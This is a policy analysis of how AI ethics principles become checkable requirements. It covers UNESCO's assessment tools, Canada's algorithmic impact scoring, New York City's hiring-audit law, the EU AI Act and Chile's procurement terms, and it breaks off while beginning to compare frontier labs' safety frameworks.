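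Apolitical reports that several participants called the exercise transformative, and that it started conversations about responsible AI that their organizations had not been having. Chile's readiness assessment had a similar effect. But people who volunteer for a pilot are probably more interested in ethics than most buyers, so other teams may be less enthusiastic.

As Apolitical summarizes them, the issues in Peru and Paraguay are mostly about the assessment, not the AI systems. For Bogotá, the summary gives two broad areas of concern but no specific fault. Apolitical considers the findings specific enough to act on, but acknowledges that the published record doesn't show what changed afterwards. It is unknown whether Bogotá altered how it handles Chatico's data, or whether any of the institutions paused a system, renegotiated a contract or wrote down a stopping rule.

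The clearest result was that teams wanted UNESCO to provide an interactive online version, plainer language, more environmental and social indicators, and a modular structure so that they could concentrate on the parts most relevant to them. None of these changes would add a pass mark. A modular structure would make the assessment quicker to complete, but it would also let a team skip the section it was most likely to do badly in. UNESCO could prevent this by making a few sections compulsory for any system that affects people's income, health or freedom.

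According to Apolitical, UNESCO is already using the requests to revise the assessment, but it is unclear whether the revision is finished. *AI in Public Sector* (2026), by the UNESCO CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, includes a template for public bodies that partly overlaps with the assessment, but the template is a separate tool for making governments' use of AI more transparent.

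More pilots should follow from the European Commission's 18-country project, but UNESCO's November 2025 description of it didn't name the countries or give any results from impact assessments. A separate project on AI supervision in the European Union may be a harder test. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* includes a plan to study how the impact assessment could help the authorities that supervise AI there. A project team can use the assessment without a pass mark because it only has to satisfy itself, but a supervisor that orders a company to withdraw a product has to show which requirement the product failed. The 64 possible combinations of ratings wouldn't show that, because there is no rule for which ones fail.

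## At which points do principles fail to become checkable requirements?

Following one principle through both of UNESCO's tools shows where a requirement gets lost. The principle that people should know when an AI system is involved in a decision about them is a good test case. Few people dispute it, and checking whether a letter contains a notice is much easier than checking for fairness or dignity.

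### One principle in both tools

In paragraph 38 of the Recommendation, UNESCO writes that people "should be fully informed when a decision is informed by" AI algorithms or based on them. They should also be able to ask for an explanation and, if the decision affects their rights, put their case to a staff member who can correct it. This wording is usefully broad because it covers decisions that officials make with the help of software. If a welfare ministry's software sorts applications and an official signs each refusal, the software has still informed the decision, so a mother refused child benefit should be told about the software.

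The principle appears twice in UNESCO's readiness assessment. Question 1.3 is whether the government tells the public about AI systems that "profile or make decisions about them" in public services. This is narrower than the principle, which covers decisions "informed by" AI. A ministry that uses software to sort applicants but has officials sign every refusal could reply that the software makes no decisions, unless it counts sorting as profiling. The question also covers the whole government, so neither yes nor no is accurate if the tax office sends notices and the welfare ministry doesn't.

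Question 2.2.6.1.2, a due process item, is whether there is any situation in which people "must be informed" that they are interacting with an AI system. The word "must" is an improvement because it points to a duty. But the question doesn't cover a mother whose form is sorted by software in a back office, because she never interacts with that software. One situation is also enough for a yes, so a country that only requires chatbots to identify themselves gives the same answer as a country that requires a notice with every automated refusal.

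UNESCO's impact assessment restores most of the original principle. Question 10.2.1.2 is whether people affected by the system, directly or indirectly, are "made fully aware" when AI informed a decision about them. A follow-up question covers the reasons for the decision, its benefits and its limitations. Because the question concerns one named system, a yes or no can at least be accurate. However, the buyers are answering about what applicants know, and they could say yes because the ministry's website has a page about AI.

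| Part of the check | Recommendation, paragraph 38 | Readiness, 1.3 | Readiness, 2.2.6.1.2 | Impact assessment, 10.2.1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Yes: decisions that AI informed or made | Partly: all public services at once | Partly: interactions, not decisions | Yes: decisions involving one system |
| Measure | No | No | No | No |
| Pass mark | No | No | No | No |
| Evidence | No | No | Partly: a link to the due process law | Partly: an audit trail, if there is one |
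| Examiner | No | Partly: the national team | Partly: the national team | Partly: an auditor, if there is one |
| Consequence | No | No | No | No |

A yes-or-no answer is not a measure here because someone can give it without counting anything. The word "fully" could set a pass mark of 100%, meaning every person every time, or it could mean that each notice should be complete.

The impact assessment comes closest to a check. In the same section, UNESCO asks whether anyone audits the system, who oversees the audit, and whether an audit trail records every decision the system takes. An examiner looking for missing notices would need this record, but none of the questions link the audit to the notices.

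### The missing check

For the welfare ministry, a complete check might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Object | Every decision on a benefit application that the ministry's software scored, sorted or made |
| Measure | The number of decisions without a valid notice in a random sample of 200. A valid notice reaches the applicant no later than the decision, says that the ministry used software, and explains how to ask for the reasons |
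| Pass mark | None of the 200 |
| Evidence | The ministry's log of decisions and its copies of the letters |
| Examiner | The state audit office, which draws a new sample every three months |
| Consequence | The ministry finds and informs everyone who missed a notice, restarts their time limit for appeals, and stops using the software on new applications until a fresh sample passes |

At five minutes per file, the examiner would need about 17 hours.

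If every decision in a random sample of 200 has a notice, some people outside the sample may still have missed one, but we can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1.5%. If 1.5% of all decisions lacked a notice, the chance that a randomly chosen decision had one would be 0.985, and the chance that all 200 did would be 0.985^200, or about 4.9%. A ministry with a failure rate of 1.5% or more would therefore get a sample with no missing notices less than one time in twenty. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, here 200, when a random sample contains no failures.

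In a ministry that makes 40,000 such decisions a year, 1.5% is 600 people. If that seems too many, a clean sample of 600 files would lower the limit to 0.5%, or 200 people. A clean sample of 200 gives roughly the same percentage whether the ministry makes 40,000 decisions or four million.

The pass mark of zero missing notices is strict: a ministry that forgets one notice in 200 on average would fail about 63% of the time. Allowing two missing notices would let it pass about 92% of the time, but a pass would then show only that the failure rate is below about 3.1%. Statistics can't determine which rule is better, because that depends on how much a missed notice harms an applicant and how much a false alarm burdens the ministry.

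The calculation is valid only if the examiner picks the files at random and the log is complete. If the ministry chose the files, or the log left out a system that a supplier had added in an update, a clean result would mean very little. The measure is also narrower than the principle, since one sentence on page nine of a letter would count as a notice. The examiner could also phone 20 of the applicants and ask whether they knew about the software.

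### Seven points of failure

Comparing this check with UNESCO's questions shows seven points at which a principle can fail to become a requirement. All seven also occur elsewhere in the two tools.

| Point of failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Existence stands in for performance | The readiness assessment covers whether new public employees must take a digital skills programme, but not whether they learn anything from it |
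| Terms have no definition | The impact assessment refers to "meaningful human oversight" of decisions, which could include an official who approves 300 refusals a day |
| There is no pass mark | Teams state how long they take to review a complaint, and can answer two days or two years |
| A supplier holds the evidence | Buyers report whether the training datasets are "known and traceable", and may have to take the seller's word for it |
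| The assessed party answers for itself | The project team says whether it has checked its own auditors for conflicts of interest |
| Nothing follows from failing | A team can report that the system had a discriminatory effect on particular groups and continue to the next question |
| Nobody has to measure again | Teams should revisit the impact assessment "at regular intervals" after launch, but they choose the interval |

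Definitions and pass marks are the easiest to add, since a ministry could write both on one page. Getting evidence from a supplier is harder. UNESCO suggests that when bidders fill in parts of the impact assessment, their answers should help decide who wins the contract. A bidder that admits a weakness may then lose to one that hides it. A contract that gives the buyer's auditor access to the system before the final payment would reduce this problem.

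Establishing an independent examiner and a consequence for failing usually requires a law, or at least an order from someone above the project team. Without both, easier improvements such as a pass mark can mislead. A ministry with a pass mark but no outside examiner can announce that 100% of its letters contained a notice, and the public can't tell whether anyone checked the letters.

### Can principles become requirements at all?

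The check for notices was easy to write partly because people broadly agree on what a notice is. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that many AI principles are much harder to translate into practice. At least 84 initiatives had published principles by then, and many had converged on principles that closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. He considered this resemblance misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacked: a shared aim of patient health with a duty to put the patient first, long-standing professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

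According to Mittelstadt, doctors rarely refer explicitly to high-level principles in their everyday decisions. They mostly work within institutional policies and precedents, which ethics committees, licensing bodies and professional societies have helped develop. An AI developer who reads "be fair" has no such system to turn to.

His other argument concerns words such as fairness and dignity, which he calls "essentially contested concepts". People can sincerely disagree about what these words require, so agreeing on the word hides a disagreement that comes out only when somebody writes the rule. Agreeing on a principle therefore doesn't justify any particular rule based on it, and each step from one to the other needs its own justification.

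Even the check for notices requires choices that the principle leaves open. UNESCO's member states adopted a text saying that people should be informed, but they didn't agree that the notice must arrive by the time of the decision, that none of 200 notices may be missing, or that a failure should halt the software. A finance minister could accept the principle and reject all three requirements. A parliament can debate and vote on these choices. If the wording stays vague, whoever runs the system makes them instead, often without telling anyone.

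In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) tried to measure the gap between principles and practice. They collected 100 principles from 29 countries, but their 121 implementations came from only 14 countries. Transparency was the most cited principle. They attributed the gap to a lack of effective tools and practical training.

However, their definition of an implementation was generous. The 121 included 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines and 20 laws or regulations. A guideline may be nearly as vague as the principle it is meant to implement, so counting it as an implementation repeats the mistake of assuming that something works because it exists. Their figures therefore probably understate the gap.

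Later papers often repeat that the gap exists but don't always add new evidence. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little sign that ethics frameworks have changed how developers design AI systems, but cites Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this. It also mentions surveys in which developers generally understood at least some ethical implications of their work but felt pressure to focus on performance and innovation. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) includes UNESCO's Recommendation among frameworks that rarely give operational detail on preparing data, aligning models or monitoring them after launch. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites scholars who warn that companies can publish an ethics statement instead of being truly accountable.

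*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) combines existing ethical guidelines into a set of requirements for the documents that describe an AI model. A reader can use these requirements to check what a document covers, but confirming that what the developer wrote is true still takes an examiner with access to the model.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) challenges the idea of a gap between principles and practice. It draws on interviews with 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. People in this field broadly share the aim of stopping exploitation, so a lack of good intentions can't easily explain their differences. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people's institutions and professions shaped which problems they recognized as ethical, and which of those problems led to a change in the system. They argue that people work out what a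 principle means as they deal with particular data and users, rather than starting with a finished principle and then failing to apply it.

Some researchers and developers have treated features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. The choice of feature therefore helps determine who comes under suspicion, even though it looks like a technical decision. An examiner could find that a system detects a feature correctly 95% of the time and still miss that the feature is a poor sign of trafficking.

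This is a good reason to involve affected people in choosing the measure, but not to give up on measuring. Welfare applicants would probably have pointed out that nobody reads page nine. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it covers one field and Do-Ngoc and Carmel don't treat their interviewees as representative of their professions.

### What companies disclose

Companies' public documents also contain far more general commitments than specific practices. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and draws on more than 100,000 data points.

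| What the company reports | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| At least one kind of impact assessment | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organization | 15.4% |
| Alignment with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
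| An ethical impact assessment | 5% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
| An external AI ethics advisory board | 0.8% |

The register may be the most important item for an examiner, who can't sample systems that nobody has listed. Independent testing is even rarer. Only 9% of companies say they have controls against bias, and 2% of those mention a third-party audit, or about five companies in the whole sample.

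These figures measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A language model read annual reports, policies and web pages, and recorded a practice only if the company had stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. A company with an undisclosed internal register is counted as having none, so the true share is probably higher than 2.7%. But a company that publishes an oversight policy and ignores it still counts as having one. The sample also favours large companies.

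The report gives two conflicting figures for the share of companies that follow a governance framework, 28.7% in one place and 13% elsewhere. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because the accompanying text says nearly nine in ten companies make no such public commitment.

Fewer companies may meet a requirement when an assessment asks for proof. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which compares technology companies, found that 24 of them, slightly more than 10%, explained their internal AI governance. None showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 7% of companies reported such assessments, but the companies didn't have to prove it. The two samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but asking for proof probably explains part of the difference.

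Among companies that name a governance framework, 53% cite the European Union's AI Act and 12% cite the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, since companies seem more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. That is plausible, but companies may simply be more likely to mention a law they have to obey.

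### Should a diagnostic tool have pass marks?

The main objection is that the readiness assessment was never meant to certify countries. UNESCO calls it "a diagnostic tool" and the first step in helping governments build their capacity. A pass mark introduced too early could penalize countries for being poor, and officials might concentrate on producing the documents needed to pass.

The objection to a pass mark is right for the country questionnaire as a whole. A national pass mark would mix things a government can change this year, such as its letters to applicants, with things it can't, such as the number of data centres. Lenders and investors might treat a fail as a reason to avoid the country. Chile's experience suggests that officials would also be less candid, since officials there opened up when the consultants didn't present their questions as an evaluation.

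But diagnosis needs reference values too. A doctor compares a patient's blood pressure with a threshold without punishing the patient for exceeding it. A readiness team could likewise report that a ministry had left out the notice in 30 of 200 decisions, compare this with a target, and help the ministry improve. The objection is also much weaker for the impact assessment, whose first stated goal is to assess whether particular algorithms are in line with the Recommendation. A team can't do that without deciding what would put an algorithm out of line.

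Cost is a serious concern for poorer states. Reading 200 files is cheap, but keeping a complete log and paying an independent examiner may not be. Resources seem to matter for companies too. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 16.4% of the largest companies reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest. A government could publish its first results without penalty and introduce penalties a year or two later, once the ministry has had the time and money to fix its letters. Extra time is a better concession than a permanently lower standard, because a mother in a poor country needs to know why she lost her child benefit as much as a mother in a rich country does.

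Box-ticking is also a risk, as the sentence on page nine shows, but the present questions are even easier to tick because a ministry can answer yes without sending a single notice. The first pass marks will probably have faults, as early rules in medicine did. Mittelstadt describes how the American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, took a paternalistic view of patients, and how later standards gave more respect to their autonomy, often after scandals forced changes. Critics could identify the old code's faults because it was written down. Setting a pass mark would likewise give a ministry's critics something specific to correct if it proved too lax.

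## What happened where governments made such checks binding?

Canada, New York City and the European Union have turned principles similar to UNESCO's into legal or administrative duties, and Chile has written some of them into its terms for buying software. When a check is binding, somebody has to carry it out, or at least explain why the rule doesn't apply. But none of the four has set a general threshold for how badly an AI system must perform before it fails the check.

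### Canada: a score that sets the safeguards

Canada's rules are older than UNESCO's Recommendation. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a new system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds departments but isn't an act of parliament.

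Unlike UNESCO's impact assessment, the Canadian one turns the answers into a number. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the calculation:

1. The department answers 65 risk questions about the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, which give a mitigation score of at most 77.
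3. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

Suppose a department's software for sorting benefit applications has a raw score of 92, which is 54% of 169 and puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, just over 80% of 77, it can deduct 15% from the raw score. That lowers the score to 78.2, or 46%, and moves the software to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the software would get no deduction and stay in Level III.

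The level determines what the department has to do. These were the main differences before the government amended the directive in June 2025:

| Measure | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
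| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval before launch | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

Under these rules, that one mitigation point would have determined whether a human had to make the final decision on each application. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, kept this difference between Levels II and III but extended the notice requirement to Level I.

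The scoring fills a gap in UNESCO's tool, where a team can rate a harm as catastrophic and continue without addressing it. The score measures a project's risk, not how well the system works, and a high score brings more safeguards but doesn't block the system. Whatever the score, departments must also test the data and model for accuracy and bias before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes, but the directive sets no minimum accuracy. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that people implementing it had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet", but nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca).

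Two features of the scoring can make a serious project look mild. First, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance about a risk lowers the raw score. Second, the questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 of the 169 points (36%), so a system with the worst possible answers to all of them would still be in Level II unless the other sections added at least 27 points.

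### What the Canadian score missed

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how this works for a real benefits system. When new information arrives about an unemployment insurance claim, an official may have to recalculate the benefit. The department wanted a model to predict which recalculations would change nothing, so that it could close them and have staff focus on the rest. The project had a raw score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire and was rated Level I.

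The department reported that the model identified claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". The department said that, in the worst case, the model could classify someone who was owed more money as needing no change, but it rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". At Level I, the directive then required no notice, peer review or human decision.

The department planned random manual checks, and an officer would recalculate a claim if the person asked about it. But a mother who doesn't know that software has closed her file has little reason to ask. If the 90% figure means that nine in ten closed cases needed no change, 10,000 of every 100,000 closures would be wrong, though some of those errors would favour the claimant.

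*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in the immigration department's software for sorting visitor visa applications. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application. The department placed the software in Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

The researchers compared this assessment with Reddit posts by applicants, who worried about how long they would wait as well as about refusals. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and didn't know whether to apply again. The posts aren't representative and can't show that the software caused any particular delay, but they suggest that an assessment focused on refusals can miss harm caused by waiting. The form also leaves little room to explain such harm, since only nine of the 65 risk questions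 ask for a long answer.

Evidence on compliance comes mostly from the government itself. *CIMM* (2023), a reply from the immigration department (IRCC) to a member of parliament, lists seven published assessments, all in Level II. The department said it had not found itself or any employee in breach of the directive, and it reported a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. This record may be accurate, but it is weak evidence because the department fills in the assessment form itself. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the assessments are meant to be publicly available "and some are".

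Peer review is the main outside check. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer should first confirm the impact level and stop if the answers need correcting. That is the right place to start, but the department chooses the reviewer and may pay them. Level I projects get no review, so if a department wrongly scores a project as Level I, nobody outside has to check the score.

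Defenders of the directive can point out that these faults are known because departments had to publish their answers. Anyone can read that the insurance model's worst case is an unpaid benefit and dispute the rating beside it, whereas the published record of UNESCO's pilot in Bogotá contains no specific fault to dispute. Explainability also affected the design of the visa software. Peer reviewers recommended that the immigration department experiment with more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain.

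### New York City: one number, few published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from a company that sells audits, employers' main duties are to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023.

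The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%), the impact ratio is 0.70 for women (21 divided by 30) and 1 for men. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

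The law sets no minimum for this ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The published figure could still help a rejected candidate in a discrimination lawsuit, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

One argument for leaving out a pass mark is statistical. If a tool is equally likely to select men and women, at a rate of 30%, but only 30 of each apply, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would fall below 0.8 more than half the time by chance alone. A fixed limit would therefore need a minimum sample size or a margin of error. Pooling data from several employers gives auditors a larger sample but can hide a problem at one of them. If nine employers of equal size select both sexes at 30% and a tenth selects 30% of men and 21%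 of women, the pooled ratio is 0.97, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.7.

The ratio also misses harms that don't fall along lines of race or sex. *Null Compliance*, a study of employers under the law, calls "disparate impact audit" a better term than "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias against a few groups. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a lawsuit alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, but the law's audits don't cover age. It also describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. An app that made this mistake equally often for every group could have a perfect impact ratio.

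Few employers seem to have published anything under New York City's AI audit law. About ten weeks after it took effect, Fleischer-Black could find public results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* (2024) later checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the definition of a covered tool is narrow. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the software's score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. It doesn't have to publish that conclusion, so someone who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that its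 software isn't covered, or is breaking the law.

The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints. The 17 cases were only potential breaches, but such a large difference suggests that the agency's review missed a lot.

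Fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500, which a large employer may not notice unless the city counts each day as a separate violation. Defenders can reply that the law was the first of its kind and that its problems are fixable. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better enforcement would help with employers who ignore the law, but would do little about those who can lawfully decide that it doesn't apply to them.

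### The European Union: duties waiting for standards

The European Union's AI Act is much broader. Its high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, govern their data, document the systems, make human oversight possible and monitor performance after sale. Organizations that use the systems have separate duties.

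One of these checks is the fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who could be affected, what harm could follow, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

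The assessment's content is close to that of UNESCO's impact assessment, but an authority also receives the results. The Act has no scoring rule and no level of risk at which the organization must stop. A private employer with a high-risk hiring tool usually doesn't have to do this assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 also doesn't include the assessment among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the penalty for skipping it depends largely on national law.

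The Act is better at informing people about AI. According to Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), someone can ask for an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similar effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The organization must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A mother refused child benefit could therefore learn what the software did. She would have to know to ask, but a separate duty to inform people addresses this.

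Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves Europe's standards bodies to work out how a company can show that it has reached that level. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. For most systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, the supplier can check its own compliance without an outside examiner.

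The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and did not publish *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) until May. Companies were therefore approaching the start date without knowing how to comply or, in some cases, whether they had to.

In European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission proposed making the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether the standards were ready, with latest possible dates. It presented the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens on people, businesses and administrations. Regulation 2026/1744 instead set fixed dates:

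| Kind of high-risk system | Original start | Revised start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The case for delay is stronger here than it was for Chile's data protection law, because a vague duty with large fines could lead companies to spend heavily on the wrong safeguards. But the delay means that people harmed by a high-risk system before December 2027 can't rely on the Act's specific duties, though they can still use data protection and discrimination law. Late standards also benefit any company that sits on a standards committee and is in no hurry to finish. Fixed dates limit this advantage if lawmakers don't move them again.

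European lawmakers were probably right not to write every measure into the Act. An accuracy test for medical software makes little sense for software that ranks job applicants, and legislators would have trouble keeping hundreds of such tests up to date. But this choice has left the Act's high-risk duties with no record of enforcement more than two years after the Act became law.

### Chile: requirements in the contract

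Chile took a smaller step that didn't depend on its AI bill. ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, worked with GobLab, the university lab that took part in UNESCO's pilots, to write standard tender terms for data science and AI projects. The terms cover data protection, transparency, explainability and bias. UNESCO's country report found that Chile had no rules for buying AI, and the terms fill part of that gap. They aren't evidence of the assessment's effect, because GobLab had started its work on ethical purchasing before UNESCO's 2023 consultations.

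Contracts can make a principle specific. A ministry buying software to sort benefit applications could require the supplier to test it on 1,000 past cases, report errors separately for urban and rural applicants, and accept a lower payment if either error rate is above 3%. (These numbers are illustrative.) Signing would bind the supplier without a new regulator or a vote in Congress.

The weakness is that someone in the ministry has to choose the 3% and check the test. Standard terms can prompt a buyer to ask for evidence of bias testing, but an inexperienced buyer may accept a general assurance instead. Tender terms also don't cover software that a ministry builds itself or uses for free, and they may not cover an AI feature added in an update to an existing product. The contract is between the ministry and the supplier, so a rejected applicant generally can't enforce it.

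Chile's transparency rules have a similar gap. People can request public documents under the freedom of information law, but they may not know there is anything to request. The Council for Transparency, which oversees that law, issued recommendations in 2024 on what public bodies should disclose about algorithms. Ministries can decline to follow them.

Chile's approach is well designed, but it is unclear how many tenders have used the standard terms, or whether any supplier has lost a contract or a payment because of them. ChileCompra runs the state's online purchasing platform, so it should be able to count the tenders at little cost.

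### The four checks side by side

All four governments defined what they wanted examined, but the later parts of the check are much less complete:

| Part | Canada | New York City | European Union | Chile's tender terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Systems that support federal administrative decisions | Tools that dominate a hiring or promotion decision | Listed high-risk uses and products | Projects bought under the terms |
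| Measure | Points for risk and mitigation | Impact ratio by sex and race | Left largely to standards | Chosen by the buyer |
| Pass mark | None; points set the safeguards | None | Left largely to standards | Only if the buyer sets one |
| Evidence | Published answers, with peer review from Level II | Selection or scoring data | Technical documentation | The supplier's bid and test results |
| Examiner | The department and its chosen reviewer | An independent auditor hired by the employer | Often the supplier, then public authorities | The buyer |
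| Consequence | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board | Fines of $500 to $1,500 | Large fines for many duties; authorities can order withdrawal | Whatever the contract provides |

New York has the most precise measure, probably because its rule covers the narrowest range of tools. Those tools all select people from a list, so a single ratio can work for all of them. Canada's directive covers systems for purposes as varied as visas and unemployment insurance, so it uses general questions about risk that apply to every system but don't measure how well each one performs.

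The assessed party often makes the first decision about whether the rule applies. A New York employer judges how much weight it gives a score. In the European Union, a supplier can conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow task in one of the listed areas. Canadian departments have to interpret the directive's scope, and The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* reports that the government's internal reviewers found the rules too narrow. The boundary can be hard to draw, as with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool the immigration department uses to condense visa files for officers. The department maintains that Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions, while lawyers worry that officers rely on its summaries instead of reading the full application.

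A wider definition would catch more of these tools, but it would also require assessing a lot of harmless software. Registration would take less work. Organizations could list every tool they use in a regulated area, including those they consider exempt, with a sentence explaining each exemption. An examiner could then check a sample of these explanations.

Canada already has part of this in its federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. The register contained 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal organizations, though some of the others may not use AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that entries rarely explain how staff are trained or how they exercise judgement when using a system. The register therefore offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can learn that a system exists and still not know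 how to challenge what it did to them.

A register also needs an examiner who looks for problems. New York's agency had a law, a measure and the power to impose fines, but it still found only one case in 32. The comptroller, who answers to neither the employers nor the agency, checked the agency's work and found 17 potential cases it had missed.

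## How checkable are today's frontier safety frameworks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test the system itself and have rules for acting on the results, which neither of UNESCO's tools requires. The weak part of their frontier safety frameworks is the capability thresholds. Nearly all of them are written descriptions, so the company has to judge whether a model fits.

An outsider with only the published rules and evidence couldn't have predicted two verdicts from the second half of 2026, OpenAI's on hacking and Anthropic's on AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons, from the same period, was easy to guess but almost impossible to derive from the rule.

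### How the frameworks work

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. It puts capability thresholds first among the elements these frameworks share.

A framework names a danger and describes the level of model ability at which that danger becomes severe. If tests show that a model has reached that level, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. Senior people at the company decide whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

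Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

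OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

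Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In April the company also introduced "tracked capability levels" for some dangers, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' policies, before the company can release a model widely, an internal body has to approve a safety case, which is a written argument that the model is safe enough.

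| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind |
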